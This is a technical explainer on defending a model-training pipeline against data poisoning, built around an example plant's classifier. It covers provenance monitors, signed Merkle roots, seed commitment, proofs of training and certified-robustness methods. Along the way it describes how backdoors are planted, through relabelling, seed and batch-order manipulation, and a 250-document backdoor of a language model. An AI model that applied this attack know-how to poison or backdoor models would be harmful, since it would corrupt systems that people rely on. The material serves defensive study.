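| Currently violated | false | Yes |
| Permanently violated | false | No |

To build a monitor for (B not used) W (B approved), where B is a batch of photographs, the engineer splits the formula into a part about the current event and a part about the rest of the run. The formula p W q is equivalent to "q holds now, or p holds now and p W q holds from the next event on". If B is approved before it is used, the formula is permanently satisfied. If the program uses B before approval, the formula is permanently violated. Until one of these happens, the same formula remains to be checked after each event, and the verdict is "currently satisfied". These three outcomes are the states of a small automaton, and the monitor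 only has to store the current state.

### A swapped batch in a six-event log

In the log below, someone replaces the photographs in batch B after the reviewer has approved it. The swap itself leaves no entry. Two characters stand for each fingerprint, which would really have 64. Three monitors read the log:

- Name: (B not used) W (B approved)
- Fingerprint: G (train on B → h = a), where h is the fingerprint of the data just loaded and a is the one the reviewer last approved for B
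- Release: F released

| Event | Name | Fingerprint | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewer approves A (3f) | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| 2. Reviewer approves B (8c) | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| 3. Program trains on A (3f) | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| 4. Program trains on B (d1) | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | currently violated |
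| 5. Reviewer approves B (d1) | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | currently violated |
| 6. Plant releases the model | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | permanently satisfied |

The name monitor reaches its final verdict at event 2 and misses the swap. At event 4, the fingerprint monitor compares d1 with 8c and finds a violation. The approval at event 5 comes too late to repair it. If this monitor had controlled the training program, it would have stopped the run before the swapped batch changed any parameters. The release monitor's early violations are harmless because they only mean the plant has not finished.

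The name formula is propositional, meaning that each of its basic statements is either true or false. To track fingerprints this way, the engineer would need a separate statement for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A data-aware logic instead uses variables such as h and a. The logic of Gianola and colleagues also has an operator ◁ for a variable's previous value, so the engineer can require a = ◁a at every event except the first and any approval of B. Without this condition, someone could change the approved fingerprint to d1 without a new approval.

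In a data-aware monitor, the automaton's transitions carry conditions such as h = a. Gianola and colleagues work backwards from the accepting states to find, for each state, which current values still allow the run to end in success. A second backward pass does the same for failure. The monitor can then detect a violation before it appears in the log. In their example, a buyer's software agent must always hold the cheapest concert ticket found so far and end up with one particular ticket costing 100 euros. Once it finds a cheaper ticket, it can no longer satisfy both rules, although it has not yet broken either.

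This backward computation may never finish. With unrestricted linear arithmetic, no algorithm can compute the verdict in every case. Gianola and colleagues prove that the computation finishes for several useful classes of formulas. One class allows comparisons such as = and <, plus lookups in a read-only database whose tables do not refer to each other in a circle. The fingerprint formula only tests equality, so it belongs to this class. A formula that counts the records from each source falls outside it because counting needs addition. The plant can have the logging program count the records, so that the monitor only compares the total with the budget.

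In this framework, facts about an item stay fixed once the item has appeared. An engineer who models batch B's fingerprint this way assumes that nobody can change B, so no trace can represent the swap. The log should therefore record a new fingerprint at every event.

### Making the log trustworthy

Event 4 exposes the swap only if the training program computes the fingerprint from the data it loads. If the program copies the fingerprint from the approval list, or computes it an hour before loading, the log will show 8c.

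The fingerprint is a content hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. To cover a whole dataset with one short value, the plant can use a Merkle tree. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes one in which each record has a leaf

ℓ_i = SHA-256(id_i ‖ y_i ‖ h_i^raw ‖ h_i^feat)

Here ‖ means joining the values end to end, id_i is the record's identifier, y_i its label, h_i^raw the hash of the original recording, and h_i^feat the hash of the processed version used in training. The program hashes the leaves in pairs and repeats this on the results until one value, the root, remains. Changing any label changes its leaf and therefore the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result is wrong.

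For the plant's 20,000 photographs, the tree has 15 levels above the leaves. Anyone who has the root can check that a given photograph belongs to the dataset with 15 further hashes, or 480 bytes. If the plant publishes the root in a log that nobody can rewrite, it cannot later pretend to have used a different dataset.

The leaf has to include the label because an attacker may change only the label. In an experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabelling 48 of about 9,600 recordings from "truck" to "car" made the model classify about 96% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Hashes of the sound files alone would not have detected the relabelling.

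The root identifies a dataset but not the person who approved it. For that, the reviewer signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The training stage can likewise sign a record containing the data root, the fingerprint of the code and the fingerprint of the finished parameters. The release gate then enforces this property:

G (release → a signed training record links the model to a data root that the reviewer signed)

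*Poisoned Acoustics* recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, because an attacker could store today's signed records and forge new ones once such computers exist. It also lists signed files as a control that catches both label flips and backdoors, but signatures catch only changes made after signing. If a contractor mislabels photographs before the plant builds the tree, the root covers the wrong labels. Signatures also offer no protection against someone who steals the reviewer's key, because the thief can sign anything.

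### Why the seed belongs in the record

Hashes and signatures on the data and code do not determine which random numbers training uses. These numbers set the batch order, the starting parameters, how training splits the data, how it distorts images and which of the network's units it switches off. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines how machine-learning software generates these numbers and how an attacker could exploit them. The attacks it reviews include reordering batches to slow training or plant a backdoor, and manipulating the random distortions to plant a backdoor without reducing accuracy.

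Default seeding methods vary widely between libraries. Prabhu and colleagues found that Keras uses a fixed string, JAX requires the user to supply a seed, and PyTorch on 32-bit Windows falls back on the system clock. A clock is a poor source of seeds because an attacker can guess its value. For one library that trains models across many clients, they calculate that an attacker who knows the server's start time to within ten seconds has only about 10 million seeds to try.

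In *SilentCall*, the seed determined the outcome of borderline runs, so an attacker who chooses the seed can also repeat training until the poison works. Suppose a poison set works with 5% of seeds. An attacker who can train 100 times and submit any model that has the backdoor has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of success. Recording only the final seed does not reveal the discarded runs, so the trainer has to commit to a seed before trying any. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a method for doing this verifiably. The plant could also publish its Merkle root first and then derive the seed from the root and the next national lottery draw.

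The record should include the seed, the fingerprint of the random-number generator's code, and the actual order of the batches. In the attack taxonomy of Prabhu and colleagues, control of the seed threatens a model's performance, privacy and fairness, but backdoors require a compromised library or framework, which recording the seed alone would not reveal. An auditor can recompute the batch order from the seed without retraining the model and compare it with the recorded order. The auditor should use an independent implementation of the generator, since a compromised one would reproduce its own malicious order.

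Signing tools such as in-toto and Sigstore can protect a library from later tampering, but they do not help if the genuine release has an unsafe random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, which finds the random functions in a library's source code and replaces unsafe calls when the library runs.

### Proofs of training

All of these records come from the machine that does the training. If the plant outsources the job, a dishonest contractor can log the approved batches and train on others. A proof of training is meant to rule this out.

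*ZKBoost* (2026), which develops such proofs for models made of decision trees, defines them by three properties. An honest trainer with dataset D and model M = Train(D) can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the training algorithm yields M. The proof reveals nothing about the data or model beyond the commitments, which makes it zero-knowledge.

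For a neural network, the trainer first commits to the data and parameters, using a commitment similar to a Merkle root, and then proves that each parameter update followed the training rule. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The prover rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers, usually modulo a large prime. Matrix products are long sums, and a procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, which a false claim has almost no chance of passing. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

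Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes a lot of computation and memory because it has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. That step used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

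*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early proofs of training covered only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. The table gives times for larger models, taken from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Xia and colleagues, 2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Hardware and settings differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

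| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A full training step | 10 million parameters | 882 s per step |
| VeriLoRA | A low-rank fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 s per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A low-rank fine-tuning step, tied to the data's provenance | Size not reported | 17–31 s per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's loss on text chosen by an auditor | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s in total |

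At Kaizen's speed, proving the plant's 2,000 updates would take about 20 days. VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning steps. Proving time depends heavily on the proof system. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, needs only tens of seconds to prove the forward and backward passes of a network with 10 million parameters.

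A buyer has to check what a proof establishes. zkLLMPoT proves how well a finished model predicts text that an auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the model. Despite its name, it proves nothing about the training data, so a backdoored model passes unless the auditor's text happens to contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues also obtained their times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations, not by timing a complete proof. *ZKPROV* (2025) reports proofs of dataset provenance for an 8-billion-parameter model in under 1.5 seconds. Since this is far less time than any of the fine-tuning systems needs for a single step, the proofs are unlikely to cover the whole training calculation.

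Even a proof of every training step shows only that some dataset produced the model. The verifier therefore has to check that the dataset commitment in the proof matches the one the reviewer signed, and that the seed matches the one the trainer committed to in advance. The proof covers training done in whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, so it does not apply to a model that the contractor trained in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

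These proofs can help auditors check confidential data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer proves that a committed dataset produced the model. Auditors can later request the result of any function of that dataset, with a proof that the result is correct. An auditor could use this to check how many records came from each source without seeing the records.

Methods that use less computation give weaker evidence. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves the parameters at intervals, and a verifier repeats parts of the training to check that they lead from one saved state to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed how to forge such records with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed, and concluded that a provably robust version requires a better theory of how deep networks train. The verifier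 can also miss a violation because it repeats only a sample of the segments. If it repeats 2 of 20 and the contractor used unapproved data in only one, it has a 10% chance of choosing that segment.

Models temporarily overfit to data they have just trained on, and Choi and colleagues use this to test whether a model saw a particular record. Their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but this experimental result does not rule out new attacks. Trusted hardware is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but the plant has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The plant could also give the same job to several contractors and investigate any disagreement, which works as long as at least one of them is honest.

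### Finding missing properties with attack graphs

A monitor checks only the properties someone thought to write. One way to find missing properties is to list who can change what and have a program work out the consequences. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, a tool that derives possible attacks on a computer network from facts and rules. The original tool models installed software, file permissions and network connections, but it treats training data like any other file. The paper adds attacks on machine learning and identifies 15 components to protect, including the labelling process, the store of finished models and the system that monitors accuracy.

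A rule written for the plant might read:

can_edit(p, f) and feeds(f, training) and not monitored(f) → can_poison(p)

Suppose the reviewer approves full-size photographs, and a script then shrinks them to 32 × 32 pixels for training. A developer can edit the script, and the monitor checks only the full-size files. The rule then implies that the developer can poison the model, for instance by making the script draw yellow dots on some of the photographs. The missing property is that training must use only the output of the reviewed script. The plant can enforce this by fingerprinting the script and the shrunken copies.

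The result is a graph of the steps each person could take to reach the deployed model. Any path without a monitored step points to a missing property. But the tool can find only the paths that its facts and rules describe, so someone has to keep those facts and rules up to date. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) could help, since it maps the attacks in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to pipeline stages. It also cites IBM research showing that attackers with valid login details could poison training data on several commercial platforms. A graph built on the assumption that only authorised staff have those details would miss this route.

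### Approved data can still be poisoned

An attacker can also submit photographs in the normal way and have the reviewer approve them. No monitor, signature or proof of training closes this route. If every check passes, and the hashes, keys and proof system are secure, the plant knows that

θ = Train(D, r) and root(D) = the root that the reviewer signed

where r is the committed seed, together with the reviewed code and any approved starting weights. The methods show that the approved data were used. They do not show that the approved data were clean, because neither equation mentions the dataset that the plant would have had without an attacker.

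If the reviewer and any content filters accept poisoned but correctly labelled photographs among the 400 from the public source, a proof of training will still correctly show that the backdoored model was trained on the approved data with the reviewed algorithm.

If the plant later learns that an attacker controlled the source, it can use the signed records to find every model trained on that source's photographs and retrain those models without the photographs. The plant can also use the records to bound the size of the attack. If no other source was compromised, the attacker contributed at most 400 photographs, so the plant can set k = 400 when it tries to prove that training resists poisoning.

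## Proving that training resists poisoning

Suppose the plant knows that an attacker inserted at most 400 of its 20,000 training photographs, but not which ones. There are about 10⁸⁵⁰ ways to choose up to 400 photographs from 20,000, so the plant cannot retrain on every dataset that might be the clean one.

A proof has to cover all of these datasets at once. Several methods do this by replacing the dataset or the parameters with a mathematical object that represents many possibilities, then tracking that object through training. They usually try to prove the two-run formula, with one run fixed to the plant's actual dataset.

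### Training a decision tree on many datasets at once

A decision tree classifies an input by applying yes-or-no tests, such as whether a reading is at most 10. Antidote, the tool presented in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, stores the training set T with a number n. The pair ⟨T, n⟩ represents Δ(T), the set of possible clean datasets, which contains T and every dataset formed by deleting up to n records from T.

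The paper's running example, relabelled here for the plant, has 13 objects with one sensor reading each:

| Label | Readings |
|---|---|
| Paper | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Battery | 0, 4, 11, 12, 13, 14 |

Suppose the tree is limited to one split. The learner scores every threshold and picks the one with the lowest score. Each side of the split adds to the score its number of records times its Gini impurity, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), where p and q are the shares of paper and batteries on that side. If the numbers of paper objects and batteries on a side are a and b, that side adds 2ab/(a + b).

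At threshold 10, the low side has 7 paper objects and 2 batteries and adds 28/9, or about 3.1, to the score. The high side has only batteries and adds nothing. The next lowest score is 4.2, at threshold 11, so the learner chooses 10. An object with a reading of 5 then goes to the low side, where 7 of 9 records are paper, and the tree classifies it as paper.

Now let n = 2, which gives 92 possible datasets. The share of paper on the low side is smallest if both deleted records are paper (5/7) and largest if both are batteries (7/7). Antidote therefore computes the interval [5/7, 1] for paper and [0, 2/7] for batteries. Plain interval division would give paper a lower bound of 5/9, because it divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, a pair that no deletion produces. With either bound, paper has the larger share, so every dataset that leads to this split gives the answer "paper".

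It remains to show that every dataset leads to this split. Antidote calculates an interval for each threshold's score. On the low side of threshold 10, p lies in [5/7, 1] and 1 − p in [0, 2/7], so p(1 − p) lies in [0, 2/7]. The batteries give the same interval, and the side has between 7 and 9 records, so the score lies in [0, 5.1]. The interval for threshold 11 is [1.25, 6.6]. Because the two score intervals overlap, Antidote has to allow for both thresholds. It also has to allow for threshold 4, whose score could be as low as 1.3. That threshold would send a reading of 5 to a side with 4 paper objects and 4 batteries, where two deletions can decide the answer.

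So the proof fails, although checking the 92 datasets by hand shows that training always chooses threshold 10 or one that splits the records identically. The intervals are too wide because two records are a large share of a 13-record dataset. With 100 objects at each reading and n still 2, the score lies between about 308 and 313 at threshold 10, and between 417 and 422 at threshold 11. Training can then choose only threshold 10, and at least 77% of the records on its low side are paper, so the proof succeeds.

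In a deeper tree, the tool repeats these steps on the side that the input falls into. It never builds the rest of the tree, since one input follows only one path. When several splits remain possible, a fast version of Antidote merges the resulting datasets into one pair ⟨T, n⟩, which can be very imprecise. In one of the paper's examples, merging two possible splits of nine records returns all nine and raises n from 1 to 5. A slower version keeps the cases separate.

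The experiments used one dataset of flowers, two of tumours, and two versions of a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens. For one image of a seven, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that no set of 192 inserted records could have changed the answer. Checking this by retraining would have taken about 10⁴³² runs. With trees of depth 2 and greyscale images, Antidote proved robustness to 64 inserted records for 38 of 100 test images, taking about 800 seconds for each.

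Running time rises steeply with depth. On black-and-white images with n = 64, the slower version took an average of 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 32 seconds at depth 3 and 933 seconds at depth 4. At depth 3, it proved 52 of the 100 test images robust, while the fast version averaged 0.7 seconds but proved only 15. On greyscale images at depth 3, the slower version timed out on every image, even with only 0.05% of the records poisoned.

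Some proofs fail because training really is vulnerable to poisoning. On the flower dataset, one side of the depth-1 tree had equal numbers of two species, so a single record could decide which one the tree predicted there. The certificate covers only inserted records. If a contractor changed a label, the clean dataset contains the same photograph with a different label, and deleting records from T cannot produce that dataset.

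### Bounding gradient descent with intervals

*Abstract Gradient Training* tracks a neural network's parameters instead of the possible datasets. In its simplest form, the method keeps a lower and an upper bound on each parameter and updates both at every training step. The bounds must contain every value that any permitted dataset could produce.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, f(x) = θx, and is trained with the loss ½(θx − y)², whose gradient is x(θx − y). The training set is (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 2), all in one batch. Training starts at θ = 0 with step size η = 0.1. The attacker may have inserted one of the four records.

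At θ = 0, the gradients are −1, −2, −3 and −4. Ordinary training averages them to −2.5 and moves θ to 0.25. Without the first record, the average is −3 and θ becomes 0.3, and without the last, the average is −2 and θ becomes 0.2. After one step, θ therefore lies in [0.2, 0.3], which is the tightest possible interval.

In the second step, each gradient is itself an interval:

| Record | Gradient for θ in [0.2, 0.3] |
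|---|---|
| (1, 1) | [−0.8, −0.7] |
| (1, 2) | [−1.8, −1.7] |
| (1, 3) | [−2.8, −2.7] |
| (2, 2) | [−3.2, −2.8] |

The smallest possible average uses the three smallest lower ends: (−3.2 − 2.8 − 1.8)/3 = −2.6. The largest uses the three largest upper ends: (−0.7 − 1.7 − 2.7)/3 = −1.7. Subtracting η times these from the old bounds gives

new lower bound = 0.2 − 0.1 · (−1.7) = 0.37

new upper bound = 0.3 − 0.1 · (−2.6) = 0.56

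The table compares these bounds with the exact range, which comes from retraining without each record in turn.

| Step | Exact range of θ | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.54 to 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.69 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.78 to 1.01 | 0.60 to 1.17 |

After five steps, the interval is about two and a half times as wide as it needs to be. One reason is that the method may leave out a different record at each step, whereas the attacker's record is the same throughout. The other is that it combines the lowest θ with a gradient that only the highest θ could produce. An exact step on a single record replaces θ with θ − ηx(xθ − y), which equals (1 − ηx²)θ + ηxy, so it multiplies the distance between two values of θ by 1 − ηx². Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ in the first expression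 as unrelated and multiplies the distance by 1 + ηx² instead.

The final bounds still prove that the prediction for an object with x = 2 lies between 1.21 and 2.35. If the plant diverts every object with a prediction above 1, the bounds also prove that the attacker could not have stopped it from diverting this one. With a cut-off of 1.5, the same claim is true, but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

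For a network, the program computes intervals for each layer's output, then for the loss, and then, working backwards, for every gradient. It picks the n most harmful records separately for each parameter, which loosens the bounds further because a real attacker has to use the same records for all of them. According to *Abstract Gradient Training*, useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. They are also weaker for cross-entropy with several classes, as in the plant's case, than for regression or two classes. The method's advantage is speed, as it typically adds less time than a second training run would take.

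The method also handles attackers who replace records. A replacement could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training must clip each component of each record's gradient to a range from −κ to κ. In the example with κ = 4 and one replaced record, the first step gives [0.05, 0.325] instead of [0.2, 0.3]. This certificate applies only if the plant trains with clipping. A third version covers small changes to up to n records, with separate limits for inputs and labels.

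All three versions assume that the starting parameters, the data order and the training settings are fixed. They also apply the budget n to each batch, which is safe but more cautious than necessary. The plant's budget of 400 is larger than its batches of 100, so the proof would give no useful result. If the plant can confirm from its signed record of the batch order that no batch contained more than nine photographs from any one outside source, n = 9 per batch covers an attacker who controlled one of those sources.

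### Keeping the parameters out of an unsafe region

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, treat training as a discrete-time dynamical system. The parameters are the state, and each batch, possibly poisoned, is an input that updates them. The requirement that the parameters never enter the unsafe region is then an ordinary safety property, G (θ is not unsafe), and control engineers already have a method for proving such properties.

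Write u(θ, D′) for the parameters after one update on the data D′. A barrier certificate is a function h that satisfies three conditions:

1. h(θ) ≤ 0 for every possible starting θ.
2. h(θ) > 0 for every unsafe θ.
3. If h(θ) ≤ 0, then h(u(θ, D′)) ≤ 0 for every D′ that the budget permits.

The first condition ensures that training starts where h ≤ 0, and the third ensures that no update can move θ out of that region. The second condition places every unsafe θ outside the region, so training cannot reach one in any number of steps.

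In the one-parameter example, suppose θ > 2 is unsafe and let h(θ) = θ − 2. Training starts at 0, where h is negative, and h is positive wherever θ is unsafe. Each update moves θ part of the way towards the best value for the records in use. That value is between 1.17 and 2, depending on which record is missing, so an update cannot move θ from below 2 to above 2. This proves that θ stays safe however long training runs, whereas the upper interval bound passes 2 at the tenth step.

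For real networks, Taheri and colleagues define a model as unsafe if its test accuracy is more than a chosen amount α below that of the clean model after the same number of training steps. An untrained model therefore counts as safe, because the clean model is no better at that point. Strictly, the state must then include the step number, because the same θ can be safe early in training and unsafe at the end.

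Proving the three conditions for every θ and every permitted poison set would give a deterministic guarantee. Taheri and colleagues call this intractable and use samples instead. They train between 1,500 and 5,000 models with different amounts of poisoning, record which ones are unsafe, and train a second neural network to act as h. They then check the conditions on N fresh samples. If the conditions failed with a probability above ε, the chance that all N samples passed would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With N = 1,800 and a required confidence of 99.99%, this gives ε ≈ 0.005.

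The resulting guarantee is statistical and covers only poison drawn in the same way as the samples, which came from three known attack methods. It would still hold if an attacker found a poison set in the remaining 0.5%. The argument also needs the third condition to hold at every training step, but the samples come only from the beginning and end of training. The sampled version is therefore not strictly a certificate.

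The budget is also unusual in limiting how far each training image may change but not how many images may change. It allows no label changes, so it excludes mislabelled batteries with yellow dots. For a small network on handwritten digits, Taheri and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 90% when every pixel of every training image may change by up to 0.13, with ε = 0.005. Without any check by h, the sampled models stayed above 90% up to a change of 0.14. The two figures are close partly because the search for h starts at 0.14 and lowers the limit until the check passes.

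Their largest model was ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. Reported run times range from 13 to 138 minutes. One ResNet experiment sampled 2,600 models, and its reported run time works out to about two seconds per model, so it may not include all of the training.

### Exact certification of very small models

Interval bounds are loose because they summarise the possibilities after each training step. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by writing the poisoning, all of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. They describe their method as the first sound and complete verifier for poisoning of models trained by gradient descent. An earlier method for graph neural networks was exact only for an idealised network of infinite width.

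A mixed-integer program asks for the best values of some variables under stated constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. Here each record i has a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker changes the record and 0 otherwise, and the budget is Σ sᵢ ≤ n. If y is the original label, 0 or 1, the new label ỹ must satisfy

y(1 − s) ≤ ỹ ≤ y(1 − s) + s

When s = 0, both bounds equal y, so the label cannot change. When s = 1, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the attacker can choose either label. Similar constraints limit changes to the input.

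Every training step then becomes a set of equations linking the parameters before and after it. Since the attacker's choices affect both the data and the parameters, these equations contain products of two unknowns, which makes the problem quadratic and much harder than a linear one. Networks and loss functions also contain expressions of the form z = max(0, v). If v is known to lie between L and U, where L is negative and U positive, a variable a that is either 0 or 1 can express this exactly:

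v ≤ z ≤ v − L(1 − a)

0 ≤ z ≤ U·a

If a = 1, the constraints force z = v and require v ≥ 0. If a = 0, they force z = 0 and require v ≤ 0. Each test record also has a variable for the model's answer, and the solver maximises the number of wrong answers.

As it runs, the solver improves two numbers: the damage done by the worst poison set found so far, and an upper bound on the damage any permitted poison set can do. When the two numbers meet, within the solver's tolerance, that poison set is a provably optimal attack and the bound is an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still sound. A better attack algorithm can therefore help with a proof by raising the first number sooner.

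The experiments were tiny. The model was always a single linear layer, and the datasets had 80, 100 and 320 training records. In one experiment with 80 records, training consisted of only 16 updates. With a limit of one hour per problem, Sosnin and colleagues could prove an attack optimal for at most five flipped labels out of 100 on an artificial dataset called Halfmoons. The exact method got only slightly further than brute force on this problem, since their own search program can find the best attack with up to four flipped labels by retraining on all of the roughly 4 million possibilities.

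The exact method did much better than faster certificates such as interval bounds, which could guarantee only 0% accuracy in all of these experiments because the datasets were so small. The exact solutions also identify the worst attack. When the attacker could shift 50 of 320 numerical labels in a medical dataset by up to 0.5, the worst attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

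Like the interval method, exact certification assumes a fixed seed and data order. It is complete only for that training procedure, and only if the solver has enough time to finish.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

A better solver would help, but probably only up to a point. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can only flip training labels and wants one test input to receive a particular label. They ask whether fewer than κ flips are enough for some linear classifier to fit all the training labels and assign the attacker's label to the test input. This question is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it in every case unless P = NP.

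The proof turns a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge, and the hard question is whether a cover with fewer than κ points exists. For a graph with m points, each training input is a list of m + 1 numbers:

| Record | Numbers that are 1 (the rest are 0) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Point i | i | − |
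| Edge between i and j | i, j and m + 1 | + |
| Test input | m + 1 | attacker wants − |

The first case is a linear classifier without a constant term, which multiplies the numbers by weights w and outputs the sign of the sum. To succeed on the test input, the attacker needs the last weight to be negative. If points i and j keep their − labels, their weights are also negative, so the sum for the edge between them is negative, which contradicts the edge's + label. The attacker must therefore flip the label of each edge or of at least one of its ends. Flipping an end is never worse than flipping the edge, so a smallest vertex cover is a smallest successful set of flips. In a triangle, any two points form a smallest vertex cover, so the attacker needs two flips.

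The published sketch also allows a constant term b, which leaves a gap in the argument. With b = −1 and every weight equal to 0.9, the points and the test input score −0.1 and the edges score 1.7, so the attacker succeeds without flipping anything. Adding κ copies of an all-zero record with the label + closes the gap. An attacker with fewer than κ flips cannot change every copy, so b cannot be negative and the argument works.

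Under the theorem's definition, an attack succeeds if any suitable classifier fits every training label, whether or not training would find it, so the theorem does not directly apply to the training runs in the exact method. Real training tolerates some errors, so an attacker may need fewer flips than this definition suggests. Still, the result makes a fast exact method for realistic poisoning problems unlikely, because the question is NP-complete even for this simple learner.

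Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate lower and upper bounds on the number of flips. For the lower bound, they divide the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add the results. This is valid because any set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works within each part. Some of the numbers are very small. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, flipping two labels was enough to allow a classifier that reads a certain 0 as a 4.

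### How far the proofs are from language models

| Method | Learner | Budget | Sound | Complete | Largest experiment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | Decision trees, tested to depth 4 | n inserted records | Yes | No | 13,007 images, n up to 192 | On average 0.3 to 933 s per image at n = 64, depending on depth |
| Interval bounds | Models trained by gradient descent | n records per batch, removed, replaced or slightly changed | Yes, for a fixed seed and data order | No | Datasets larger than those used for exact certification | Typically less than one extra training run |
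| Barrier certificates | Models trained by gradient descent | Limited change to each input, any number of inputs, no label changes | Yes if proved for every θ; the sampled version is statistical | No | ResNet18, 11 million parameters | Thousands of training runs |
| Exact certification | ReLU networks in principle, linear models so far | n changed or replaced records | Yes, for a fixed seed and data order | Yes, given enough time | 320 records; at most 5 label flips solved exactly on Halfmoons | Up to the one-hour limit per problem |

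Researchers backdoored a 13-billion-parameter language model with only 250 documents. That model is about 1,200 times as large as ResNet18, for which there is only a statistical guarantee. Sampling thousands of training runs is infeasible for a language model that large. A threat model that allows only small changes to each input also doesn't cover an attacker who inserts new documents.

Computing interval bounds for a language model would be feasible, requiring up to twice the compute of training, but the bounds would almost certainly be useless. They widen at every training step, and pretraining takes a very large number of steps. They are also loosest for the kind of loss used in pretraining, which is cross-entropy over tens of thousands of possible tokens.

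These proofs are probably closest to practical use when only the last layer of a downloaded network is trained. The learner is then linear and can start from the same parameters every time. The plant could try this with interval bounds and large batches, but the proof would assume that the downloaded weights contain no backdoor. The proof would also have to cover 400 inserted photographs, or 2% of the training set, which is a larger share than Antidote covered in its 192-record example with a much simpler learner. A plant that needs a proof for that many records may do better to switch to a learning algorithm designed to give each record little influence.

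## Certifying predictions by voting, noise and privacy

One way to limit each training record's influence is to split the data among many models and take a vote. Another is to add random noise to the data or the training steps. Both make certificates much easier to prove.

### One record, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and returns the label that the most models predict. The plant could divide its 20,000 photographs among 100 models, about 200 for each.

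A hash of each record's content determines which part it goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Assigning images to parts in order would not work, because one insertion could move all the others into different parts. They also sort each part and fix a random seed for each model, so that the same part always produces the same model. Inserting or deleting one record then changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

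Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and n₂ the number for some rival. The worst that one change can do is turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival, which cuts the lead by 2. After ρ changes, the lead is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2ρ. If a tie goes to the label with the lower class number, the winner is safe against this rival for any ρ up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the rival has the lower class number and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The certificate is the smallest of these values over all rivals.

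If 60 models answer "battery", 30 "paper" and 10 "metal", fifteen changes can tie "battery" and "paper" at 45 votes each. The lower class number wins a tie, so the certificate is 15 if "battery" has the lower number and ⌊29/2⌋ = 14 if "paper" does.

An altered record counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may be hashed to a different part and affect a second vote. A certificate of 15 therefore covers 15 inserted photographs but only 7 altered ones. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and aims each photograph at a different model.

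The certificate also applies in reverse, because turning one dataset into another takes as many insertions and deletions as turning it back. If the plant's dataset is at most 15 changes away from the clean one, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

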